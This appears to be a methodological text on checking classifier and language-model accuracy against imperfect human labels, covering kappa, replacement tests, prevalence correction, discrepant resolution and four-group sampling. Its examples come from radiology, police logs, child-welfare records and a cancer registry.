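Radiologists have long made these distinctions. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, points out that a discrepancy between a report and what later happens to the patient is not necessarily an error, and that an error is not necessarily negligence. RADPEER, a common American grading scheme, gives 1 for agreement, 2 for an understandable miss and 3 for something the reader should have caught. An added letter can record how much the miss matters. In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, for example, 2a is a minor discrepancy and 3b is a clinically significant finding that the reader should have identified.

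Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, combined this scheme with a blind first stage. They took old scans of patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and mixed in about four times as many scans of people who stayed free of it. Two radiologists read all the scans blind. On the CT scans, one of them suspected a tumour in 31 of the 60 patients and in only 3 of the 235 other people, so signs of cancer were visible in many of the old scans. The same radiologist then learned who had developed cancer and where, and graded 69 of the original reports. The radiologist agreed with 27, judged 21 to be understandable misses and judged the other 21 to be misses that the first reader should have caught. The most common cause was that the first reader had not seen the abnormality.

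Knowing where a tumour was probably makes a miss look less excusable. The officer can correct for this by looking back at their first, blind judgement. If they made the same mistake as the model, it is hard to call that mistake inexcusable. The form should also define "understandable", since people use such grades very differently. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites figures from one institution where some radiologists never gave the grade for an understandable miss and others gave it in up to 7.3% of cases.

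Reviewers often find it harder to agree on what caused an error than on whether there was one. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clinical students sorted 500 of a language model's answers to medical questions into three types of failure. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.61), mainly because two of the types were hard to tell apart. A short list of causes, with an example of each, is more useful than a long list.

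### A review of police incident logs

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) wanted to know how often a UK police force deals with mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. Control-room staff and officers had typed the 2,977 incident logs they used, over three months in one part of the force's area. The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers ran a small language model on a secure university computer. They split long logs into pieces of up to 400 words, which gave 3,850 segments.

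For each of the four problems, the model picked out up to two relevant quotations and then graded the evidence. It often gave the same text different grades on different runs, so the researchers ran it five times and combined the results into three labels: "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence".

The force already had rough labels, because control-room staff can flag a log for mental ill health, drugs or alcohol. But the flags and the model picked out largely different incidents. The model found no evidence of mental ill health in 121 of the 358 incidents flagged for it, and found strong evidence in 220 incidents without that flag. It found strong evidence for only 7 of 34 drug flags and 2 of 82 alcohol flags.

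When Relins and Birks read some of these logs, they found that flagged incidents without supporting evidence in the log were often prank calls or traffic incidents, while unflagged ones mentioned named mental-health conditions, self-harm or drug use. Staff may have based some flags on information from outside the log, such as earlier calls. People in policing also told the researchers that busy staff use the flags inconsistently. Because the flags don't reliably reflect what the logs contain, the researchers did not use them as reference labels.

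That left human review as the only standard. One reviewer read 250 segments. Relins and Birks do not give the reviewer's profession. In 40 of the segments, the model had found no evidence of any of the four problems on any run. For each problem, about 25 segments had at least four "strong" grades, and the rest came from the uncertain group. A computer picked the segments at random within each group.

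The reviewer could see the model's labels and gave each one a code. "Agree" meant the label was right, "upgrade" that it should have been stronger, and "downgrade" that the evidence was relevant but weaker than the label implied. "Invalid" meant the model's evidence was unrelated to the problem. The reviewer checked every segment for all four problems, making 1,000 judgements in total. The table shows how often the reviewer agreed with each label, and the share of incidents with any evidence of each problem before and after correction.

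| Problem | "No evidence" | "Uncertain" | "Strong evidence" | Share before correction | Share after correction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4% to 26.7%) |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 | 12.8% | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.5%) |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 | 11.9% | 8.2% (6.3% to 10.3%) |
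| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 | 9.7% | 2.9% (2.1% to 4.0%) |

Of the 34 "strong" labels for substance misuse, the reviewer downgraded 13 and called 5 invalid. The model had treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem, or had confused alcohol with illegal drugs. Among the "uncertain" labels, it had classed hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental ill health.

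Some of the 13 downgrades may reflect a change of definition rather than a mistake by the model. The model's instructions defined evidence as strong if any of it directly discussed the use of drugs of abuse. The researchers wrote simpler rules for the reviewer, which required enough evidence to be confident that the person had the problem. A form that recorded which version of the definition was used would have made this difference easy to spot.

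To correct the totals, Relins and Birks calculated how often the reviewer had changed each label and applied those rates to all 3,850 segments. They repeated this 10,000 times with random resamples of the 250 reviewed segments to obtain the ranges. The ranges account for chance in which segments the reviewer read, but not for the possibility that the model's label influenced the reviewer.

The researchers acknowledge that they relied on one reviewer but argue that another would have reached much the same result, since the largest corrections came from mistakes that any competent reader would catch. This argument is convincing for the hotel stays but less so for the "no evidence" labels, because a reviewer who knows that the model found nothing may read less carefully. The reviewer changed only 7 of these 638 labels. Because "no evidence" labels cover most of the logs, finding even a few more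 misses in the sample would noticeably raise the corrected figures.

The estimate for mental ill health has another weakness. The reviewer upgraded 5 of the 131 "no evidence" labels, but at least 91 of those segments were sampled because the model had found possible signs of another problem, such as heavy drinking. Mental ill health is probably more common in such incidents than in ordinary ones, so the corrected 22.9% may be too high.

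Relins and Birks advise against using the model's labels to flag or prioritise individual incidents. They could correct the totals because the errors followed a pattern, but the correction does not identify which labels are wrong.

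## Comparing the officer with other reviewers

Relins and Birks used only one reviewer and assumed that a second would have reached much the same result. An agency can test that assumption. An officer's verdict is a measurement with its own errors. The officer may overlook a line, apply the definition more strictly on some days than on others, or share a misunderstanding with the whole office.

### Repeat cases, a second officer and adjudication

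The easiest check is to repeat some cases. Some weeks after the review, the clerk gives the officer 20 of the 80 records again under new numbers and counts how many answers change. This measures inconsistency, but it can't reveal a mistake the officer makes every time.

Models can be inconsistent too. In their 2026 study of drug categories, Perron and colleagues ran the same language model twice on about 15,000 child-welfare records. It flagged 2,131 records for stimulants in at least one run, but 484 of these in only one run. An officer who reviews a single run could therefore be judging errors that another run would not make.

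To find mistakes that the officer makes consistently, the agency needs a second officer who judges the same records using the same written definition, without seeing the first officer's answers. Someone from another office is better, because colleagues who trained together may misread the definition in the same way.

The two officers will disagree on some records, which a third reviewer can adjudicate. The clerk should keep both officers' original judgements on file with the final one. If the final judgement replaces them, the officers will appear to have agreed on every record, and nobody will be able to work out how often they differed. Giving the adjudicator some records on which the officers agreed also helps, because otherwise nobody will notice the mistakes they both made.

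### Measures of agreement

Suppose two officers judge the agency's 80 sampled records blind, and neither finds any of them unclear.

| | Second officer: positive | Second officer: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: positive | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| First officer: negative | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Raw agreement is the share of records on which they gave the same answer, here 68/80, or 85%.

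Agreement on positives is the chance that one officer called a record positive, given that the other did. It equals 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of records both called positive and *b* and *c* are the numbers of each kind of disagreement. This gives 70/82, or 85%. The same calculation for negatives, using the 33 records both called negative, gives 66/78, also 85%.

The FDA recommends a similar pair of figures for medical tests, because raw agreement can hide a serious weakness. In one of its examples, two new tests each agree with an older method on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. One detects 40 of the 41 people the older method found positive, while the other detects only 40 of 59.

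Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If *pₒ* is the raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The first officer called 52.5% of the records positive and the second 50%. If they had assigned answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.525 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.5 of the records, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.70. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two reviewers.

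Researchers often call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", but these terms are only conventions. With 80 records, the 95% interval for the officers' kappa runs from about 0.54 to 0.86, which includes values in both categories and in the one below. The model and the reference label disagree on half of the 80 records, so the officers would probably agree more often on the agency's ordinary records.

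### When one answer is rare

Kappa depends on how common positives are, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose each officer correctly judges 92% of real positives and 92% of real negatives, and the officers' mistakes are independent.

| Share of records that are positive | Raw agreement | Agreement on positives | Agreement on negatives | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.71 |
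| 15% | 85% | 64% | 91% | 0.55 |
| 3% | 85% | 30% | 92% | 0.22 |

When only 3% of records are positive, an officer's mistakes on the many negatives outnumber the real positives, and only about a quarter of the records the officer calls positive are actually positive. The two officers make these mistakes on different records, so they rarely agree on a positive. Their 85% agreement across all records is only four percentage points above the 81% expected by chance.

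Some researchers treat this fall in kappa as a distortion and adjust for it. In 2026, Perron and colleagues reported both an adjusted kappa and the ordinary one. For yes-or-no answers, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. It would be 0.71 in every row of the table, so it would not show how unreliable the officers' positives become.

Adjusted kappa also rises if the sample contains more easy negatives. For each type of drug, the reviewer in that study compared about 100 records the model had flagged with 200 it had not. For inhalants, only 35 of the 100 flags were right, ordinary kappa was 0.42 and adjusted kappa was 0.57. Adding another 1,800 records obviously unrelated to inhalants would have raised adjusted kappa to 0.94, even though 65 of the 100 flags would still have been wrong.

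The same study's kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for five other types of drug are less impressive than they look, because its sample contained few chances to catch the model missing a drug. Half of the 200 unflagged records came from cases where the model had found no drug or alcohol problem, and the other half from cases where it had found a problem but no particular substance. Anyone who reports kappa should also include the two-by-two table and explain how the cases were chosen.

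In an ordinary error review, the model and the reference label disagree on every record, so a yes-or-no judgement must match exactly one of them. The officer's agreement rates with the model and with the label therefore always add up to 100%. In the agency's first review, the officer overturned 14 of 40 labels, and so agreed with the model 35% of the time and with the label 65%. Kappa is −0.30 for the model and +0.30 for the label.

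A negative kappa normally means that two parties agree less often than they would by chance. Here it is negative only because the sample left out all 1,895 records on which the model and label agreed. The officer could also have agreed with a far worse model 35% of the time. If the officer may also answer "borderline", the two percentages add up to less than 100%, but they still don't measure accuracy.

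### The Michigan replacement test

In a 2019 study of drug and alcohol problems in Michigan's child-welfare records, Perron and colleagues used kappa to assess whether a model could replace a human reviewer. They did this work before language models were in common use.

The state supplied 75,843 summaries of investigations from 2015 to 2017 in which caseworkers had confirmed abuse or neglect. The researchers kept the 75,809 with at least 50 words. The four social-work students, who had experience in related services, coded a random 4% of the investigations in each of the 83 counties. After dropping the ambiguous summaries, the researchers trained their models on 2,217 and set aside 739 for testing.

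A summary was positive if the caseworker described a family member's use, making or selling of drugs or alcohol as a cause of abuse or neglect, or as a risk factor for it. Cannabis alone did not count, because the state's rules on medical marijuana were changing and many summaries mentioned cannabis without enough detail to judge its importance.

The simplest model counted phrases such as "getting high" and subtracted phrases such as "negative drug test". The best models were random forests (combinations of many decision trees) built from word counts. They matched the students' labels on about 93% of the 739 test summaries. They correctly identified about 85% of the positives and 97% of the negatives.

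The replacement test used the 91 summaries that all four students had read, on which their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. The researchers swapped one student's codes for a model's, recalculated kappa, and repeated this for each student. With the two best random forests, kappa stayed above 0.80 whichever student they replaced, and it sometimes exceeded 0.84. With the phrase-counting model, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. Perron and colleagues concluded that the best models were exchangeable with the human reviewers.

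This test is useful because it doesn't assume the human is right whenever a human and the model differ. It shows that a random forest agreed with the students about as well as another student would have. But the calculation makes a poor model look better than it is, because four reviewers form six pairs and replacing one reviewer changes only three of those pairs. If kappa drops from 0.84 to 0.81, the model's own agreement with the students is roughly 0.78. For the phrase-counting model, it would be around 0.4.

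The researchers also did not set in advance how far kappa could fall, and 91 summaries are too few to detect a small difference. The models learned from the students' codes, so they would repeat any misreading the students shared. Kappa doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. The random forests missed about 15% of positives, which would exceed the invented agency's 10% limit.

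The result also did not hold equally well for every year. When the researchers ran the models on the rest of the state's summaries, the random forest's estimate of how many families had a drug or alcohol problem nearly matched the students' for 2015 and 2016, but was about 4.5 percentage points too low for 2017. That year, the state stopped automatically confirming abuse when a baby tested positive for cannabis exposure, and caseworkers had to write fuller assessments. Perron and colleagues suspect that the wording of the summaries changed and that the training data contained too few examples of the new wording, though they do not rule out chance.

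### Replacement tests for language models

Researchers have since used the Michigan labels to test language models. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, drew 250 positive and 250 negative summaries and gave them to models small enough to run on an agency's own computers. One model reached a kappa of 0.93 when it generated reasoning before answering.

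Qi and colleagues warn against comparing this kappa with the earlier ones, because half of their sample was positive. In such a sample, kappa equals recall plus the share of negatives correctly cleared, minus 1. The 2019 random forests would have scored about 0.82 on a half-positive sample, so the language model does seem to be a real improvement. It also matched the labels more closely than the students had matched one another, perhaps partly because the ambiguous summaries had been removed. The definition had also changed to cover any current or past use of intoxicating substances, whereas the 2019 students had looked for a risk to the child and ignored cannabis on its own.

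Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) also improve the replacement test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* by comparing the model directly with the person it would replace. They leave out each reviewer in turn and check, case by case, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. They give the model a small allowance because it is cheaper. The model passes if, with the allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of the reviewers. The test needs at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 cases.

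In that version, the same people must read all the cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test takes three human answers for each case, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how the group's agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%, and the limit is tighter for larger groups, where one replacement has less effect. For four reviewers who started at 0.84, like the Michigan students, agreement could fall only to about 0.83.

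Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 sets of human judgements. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used the instructions that suited it best. About 100 cases were often enough. One set, of photographs with known answers, made it possible to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

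This kind of test cannot detect a mistake that the people and the model share. When the people hardly agree with one another, even a model that answers at random may pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. An agency with one reviewing officer would have to find two more people to use it. A pass would show that the model is about as good as another reviewer, but not that it misses fewer than 10% of real positives.

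### How reviewer errors inflate rare failures

When misses are rare, even a careful officer can greatly overstate their number. Suppose a model has rejected 100,000 records, of which 500, or 0.5%, are real misses. An officer reads them all, catches 90% of the misses, and wrongly calls 2% of the other records misses. The officer would report 450 real misses and 1,990 false ones, or 2.4% of the records, which is almost five times the true rate. Reading a random sample instead would also give 2.4% on average.

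If *p* is the true rate, *s* is the share of real misses that the officer catches and *t* is the share of other records that the officer correctly clears, the reported rate is

*q* = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)

Solving this for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

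In the example, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails if the officer is as likely to call a clean record a miss as to recognize a real miss, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable well before that point.

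Reviewer errors can make the measured rate too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers, and show that the uncorrected rate is too high when a feature is rare and too low when it is common. For an officer with the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a sixth of the records are misses.

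The correction can change whether a model passes. In the agency's trial on 20,000 new records, the officer found 12 misses among 400 records that the model had not marked. Without the correction, this meant that the model missed 17% of real positives, well over the 10% limit. The table shows the corrected results if the officer catches 90% of misses.

| Share of clean records that the officer wrongly calls misses | Corrected elusion rate | Missed records | Share of real positives missed |
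|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 562 | 18% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 379 | 13% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 191 | 7% |
| 3% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The model fails if the officer wrongly flags 1% of clean records and passes if the officer wrongly flags 2%. At 4%, the corrected rate would be below zero. So the agency would need to know the officer's error rate very precisely. If the officer wrongly flagged 2 of 100 negative control cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%, which covers most of the rates in the table.

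Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. If the officer reads *n* records, *m*₀ negative controls and *m*₁ positive ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

Suppose the officer classified 98 of 100 negative controls and 45 of 50 positive controls correctly. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the interval for the elusion rate is 0% to 4.7%, which corresponds to between zero and about 800 misses. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the negative controls. Adding positive controls would barely reduce the uncertainty, because *p*² is tiny when misses are rare.

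Epidemiologists faced this problem in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty tests (1.5%) were positive, and the test's false-positive rate was thought to be about 0.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the researchers revised their estimate of the share of people who had been infected to between 0.7% and 1.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for more uncertainty about the test's error rates and obtained a range of 0.09% to 3.51%.

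Two recent studies of language models as judges show cases where the formula fails. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue of films were below zero, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. When the judge reports no defects, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates are.

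Even precise error rates may be biased if they are measured on control cases. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the application at hand. Control cases have settled answers, so they are probably easier than ordinary records, and an officer who errs on 2% of control cases may err on 4% of ordinary records.

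Reducing the errors is often better than correcting for them afterwards. A second officer could re-read every record the first called a miss, mixed with some the first had cleared. In the example with 0.5% real misses, the first officer would report about 24 misses per 1,000 records. If the second officer had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, the two would confirm about 4.5 per 1,000, close to the true 5. In practice, both officers will misjudge some of the same records, so the improvement would be smaller.

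### When the definition is the problem

Some disagreements come from slips and others from an unclear category. The two officers can tell which by comparing the passages they relied on. Suppose that in 4 of their 12 disagreements, one officer had overlooked a sentence. In the other 8, both had read the same sentence about a landlord threatening to end a lease, but they differed on whether a threat already counts as a need. More training won't settle those 8, because the definition is unclear on this point.

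The agency should rewrite a definition when many disagreements concern the same question and a rule could answer it. For example, it could specify that a threat counts once the landlord has named a date. The officers then need to test the rule on new records, since they already know how it applies to the old ones. A rule can also make a category clearer by narrowing it. Leaving out cannabis made the Michigan students' task easier, but the resulting model could not measure cannabis problems.

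Rewriting a rule won't help if competent people still differ after reading it. In the 2026 study of drug categories, the reviewer examined 100 records in which the model had found a substance problem but named no substance. In 8 of them, the wording was so ambiguous that an expert and the model could reasonably disagree about whether there was a problem. Perron and colleagues therefore argue that a model should be judged by whether its answers fall within the range of disagreement between qualified people. This is a sensible standard, but their study used one reviewer, so it could not measure that range. Without a second reviewer, a project team could excuse almost any mistake as reasonable disagreement.

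For such records, the agency should report a range. The FDA suggests calculating results twice, once with the unclear cases as positives and once as negatives. If the officer had found 6 borderline records as well as the 12 misses in the sample of 400, the elusion rate would be 3% to 4.5%, and the model would have missed 17% to 23% of real positives. Both ends are over the limit, so the agency could reject the model without deciding how to classify the six. If the limit fell inside the range, the agency would still reject the model, because its rule counts unclear records as failures.

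Majority votes can hide this kind of disagreement. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of reviewers that disagreed about the correct answer. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If housing specialists and child-protection workers mean different things by "urgent need", the result may depend mainly on how many of each the agency asked.

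When officers continue to disagree, someone senior has to decide. The decision may only correct a measurement, as when an adjudicator points out a sentence that one officer missed. But if the head of the specialist unit rules that a landlord's threat counts as a need, the ruling also determines which families get a call and how much work the unit takes on. Another agency could reasonably decide the opposite. The unit head should therefore sign and date such a ruling and give reasons, and the clerk should apply it to every record in the review, including those on which the officers had agreed.

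The ruling should also come before anyone tells the unit head how the model classified the disputed records. Otherwise the unit head could choose a definition under which the model's misses no longer count as errors. The FDA similarly advises that when an expert panel has to construct a reference standard for a medical test, it should do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

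## Correcting the accuracy figures after the review

The original accuracy figures count all 105 disputed records as the model's mistakes, but the officer sided with the model in 14 of the 40 sampled. The project team therefore corrects the figures by scaling the officer's rulings up to all the disputed records. The officer found that 8 of the 20 sampled false positives were real positives, so the team estimates that about 24 of all 60 were. The officer also found that 6 of the 20 sampled false negatives were real negatives, so about 13.5 of all 45 were, which leaves about 31.5 real misses. The correction raises true positives from 255 to about 279, recall from 85% to 90% (279/310.5), and precision from 81% to 89%.

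Both new figures are biased in the model's favour, and would be even if the officer had read all 105 records and judged every one correctly.

### Why the revised scores are too high

The team changes a label only where it disagreed with the model's prediction, so a change can turn a disagreement into an agreement but can't do the opposite. If the prediction and the label are wrong in the same way, the officer never sees the record, and the prediction still counts as correct.

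Even random changes to the labels would raise the scores. Suppose the agency tossed a coin for each disputed record and changed the label on heads. On average, 30 of the 60 false positives would become true positives, and 22.5 of the 45 false negatives would remain. Recall would be 285/307.5, or 93%, and precision would be 90%, a larger improvement than the officer's review produced.

The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and shows the problem with an example of 220 people who each take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The example also gives everyone's true condition, which researchers would rarely know in a real study.

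| New test | Older test | People | Really have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 |

The new test finds 40 of the 44 positives identified by the older test, or 90.9%. Suppose a laboratory then uses a perfect third test on the nine people whose results differ, and the new test is right about eight of them. If the laboratory corrects the older test's results to match the third test, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 positives, or 97.8%, with no false positives. In truth, 51 people have the condition and the new test finds 44 of them, or 86.3%. The first two tests agree on 211 people but are wrong about seven of them, including six who have the condition and test negative on both. The third test would have found those six, but the laboratory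 used it only where the first two disagreed.

The FDA advises manufacturers not to present the revised table or calculate sensitivity from it. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by resolving only the disputes, even with a perfect third test. Resolving them shows which method is right more often when the two disagree (here by 8 to 1), but not how accurate either method is.

Laboratories have still used the method of retesting only disputed samples. Patel, Sachdev and colleagues (2010), in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, compared their own inexpensive DNA test with an older microscope method on samples from 274 women in Delhi. The two tests disagreed on 28 samples, and the team ran a third test on only those. It confirmed 11 of the 24 infections that only the new test had found, which raised the new test's precision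 from 71.0% to 84.3%. The team counted a sample as infected if any two methods found an infection, so the new test's own result helped decide whether it was right.

The practice continues in *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), where researchers compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested the samples on which they disagreed with a third test, and took the majority result as the standard. When the first two tests agree, their result becomes the standard even if both are wrong.

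### Whether the original scores are any better

Ignoring the officer's findings would leave the original 85%, which is also biased. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that the direction of the bias depends on where the faulty labels are, and there are four possibilities.

| Truth | Reference label | Model output | Effect of the faulty label on measured recall | Can an error review find it? |
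|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Positive | Makes it too low | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Makes it too low | Yes |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Makes it too high | No |
| Negative | Positive | Positive | Makes it too high | No |

Some faulty labels make recall too low, and others make the model look better than it is. In the original score, the two kinds partly offset each other and may, by chance, cancel out entirely. An error review corrects only the first kind, leaving the second kind in place.

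The revised score can still be closer to the truth than the original. If the labels are poor and the model is good, nearly all the faulty labels may be among the disputes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical test that actually finds 98% of positives but appears to find only 67.1% because the standard it is judged against is inaccurate. Resolving the disputes would improve that estimate. They conclude that either figure could be the less biased one, and an agency that has read only disputed records can't tell which.

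The one sound use of the revised figures is to reject a model. If the officer judges the disputed records correctly, true recall and precision can't be higher than the revised figures, apart from sampling error, because any faults still hidden among the agreement cases would lower them. If the agency's model still missed 20% of real positives after the officer had removed all the errors wrongly counted against it, it would break the 10% limit whatever the agreement cases showed. The actual figure is 31.5/310.5, or 10.1%, which is so close to the limit and based on so few cases that the project team could easily argue for a pass.

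### The four-group estimate

To remove the bias, the agency needs a four-group sample, which lets it estimate how many real positives each group contains.

As with strata, a group of *N* records contains about *Nr* real positives if the officer finds a share *r* of its sample positive. Number the groups as follows:

1. model positive, label positive
2. model positive, label negative
3. model negative, label positive
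4. model negative, label negative

The model has found the real positives in groups 1 and 2 and missed those in groups 3 and 4, so

recall = (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂) / (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂ + *N*₃*r*₃ + *N*₄*r*₄)

precision = (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂)

The ordinary error review uses the same formulas but measures only *r*₂ and *r*₃. It assumes that every agreement case has the right label, so *r*₁ is 1 and *r*₄ is 0.

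Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the estimate with 3,000 invented specimens. The new test and the older one are both positive on 1,800, only the new one is positive on 600, only the older one on 200, and neither on 400. A laboratory runs a perfect test on 200 specimens from each group, and their results imply that it finds 190, 80, 30 and 30 positives, respectively. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 real positives that the new test found and 30 + 60 = 90 that it missed, so its recall is 95.6%. The original figure was 90%. Resolving only the disputes would have given 98.6%, which is closer to the truth, whereas in the FDA's example the original figure was closer.

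With 800 perfect tests, the laboratory estimates recall to within about 1.4 percentage points. Without the sorting done by the two cheaper tests, it would have needed about 1,450 perfect tests for the same precision.

The formulas assume that the final judgement is correct. The FDA accepts the method only if the third test is a reference standard. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect standard. They report that experts typically advise against resolving only the disputed cases, but add that versions that also sample cases where the tests agree need more research.

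### The agency's corrected figures

Suppose the agency's officer now reads 200 records blind and in random order: the 40 disputed records from the first review, 60 of the 255 agreed positives, and 100 of the 1,640 agreed negatives. The officer reaches the same conclusions as before on the disputed records. Of the agreed records, the officer finds that 6 of the 60 positives are actually negative and 2 of the 100 negatives are actually positive, so the model and the label were both wrong on these 8.

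| Group | Records | Read | Found positive | Estimated real positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed positives | 255 | 60 | 54 | 229.5 |
| Apparent false positives | 60 | 20 | 8 | 24 |
| Apparent false negatives | 45 | 20 | 14 | 31.5 |
| Agreed negatives | 1,640 | 100 | 2 | 32.8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 78 | 317.8 |

The model found 229.5 + 24 = 253.5 of about 318 real positives, so its recall is 80%. The next table compares the three sets of figures.

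| Measure | Against the labels | After the error review alone | Four-group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Share of real positives missed | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 81% | 89% | 80% |

Corrected precision is close to the original figure because the 24 label errors that counted against the model nearly cancel the 25.5 that counted in its favour. Recall is lower than the original figure, mainly because of the 2 misses among the 100 agreed negatives. Each of those 100 records represents 16.4 records in the full group, so the 2 misses count as almost 33, which is more than all the real misses among the apparent false negatives.

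They also account for most of the uncertainty. The variance of a group's estimated number of positives is roughly

*N*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*

where *m* is the number of records read. Because *N* is squared, the largest group usually dominates. The variance is about 527 for the agreed negatives and 21 for the apparent false negatives. If the officer had found no misses among the 100 agreed negatives, estimated recall would have been 89%, and with three it would have been 76%. By Wilson's method, 2 in 100 could mean a true rate of 0.6% to 7%, which puts recall anywhere from 63% to 86%. Allowing for chance in the other three groups as well only widens this to 63% to 87%.

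To narrow the range, the officer should read more agreed negatives. Finding 8 misses in 400 would give a range of about 73% to 84% from that group, and the extra reading would take 50 hours. Reading more disputed records would hardly change the range.

If the officer wrongly labels even 1% of clean records as positive, about one of the two missed positives is probably the officer's mistake. Without it, recall would be 84%. A second officer should check both records.

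The result is clear enough for a decision despite the uncertainty. The model misses somewhere between 13% and 37% of real positives, so it fails the agency's 10% limit even at 13%. About 20% of the records it marks are false positives, which is within the 30% limit.

### The two reviews in Kentucky

The Kentucky Cancer Registry's classifier had both kinds of review, so they can be compared on real data. Hands and colleagues read only disputed reports, while the registry staff judged 600 reports selected regardless of whether the model agreed with the label.

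Only 4 of the 30 apparent false negatives that Hands and colleagues read were real misses. All 4 were rare conditions, such as an uncommon head and neck cancer, that the training data may not have covered well. Of the 9 apparent false positives that turned out to be reportable, four described obvious cancers at common sites, three described a non-malignant condition of the womb lining that the registry must record, and two described rare cancers. The other 21 false positives were mostly skin, cervical and digestive-tract conditions that the registry does not record, or reports with ambiguous wording.

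The larger review used a sample of 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels read each report in full, independently and blind. They applied the 2024 national coding rules and used only the text of the report. One judged 247 reports reportable and the other 219. A third specialist settled their disagreements, which brought the final count of reportable reports to 239.

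The staff reversed 62 reportable labels. The model had reproduced 61 of them, so a review of the model's errors could have found only one. The staff reversed only one non-reportable label, on a report that contained the words "New diagnosis CML" (chronic myeloid leukaemia), which the model had correctly flagged as reportable.

Some of the 62 reversals may reflect a difference in rules rather than carelessness. The researchers had counted the category "History of Cancer" as reportable, and the staff reversed all six sampled reports in that category. The other 56 reversals came from the 293 reports marked "Needs Review".

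These results allow a rough correction of the model's precision. In the whole test set, the model marked 179,550 reports as reportable, and 154,102 of them had a reportable label.

| Basis | Marked reports that are truly reportable | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 154,102 | 86% |
| Error review alone | about 161,700 | 90% |
| With agreement cases, using the staff's finding on non-reportable labels | about 123,500 | 69% |
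| With agreement cases, using the researchers' 9 in 30 | about 130,300 | 73% |

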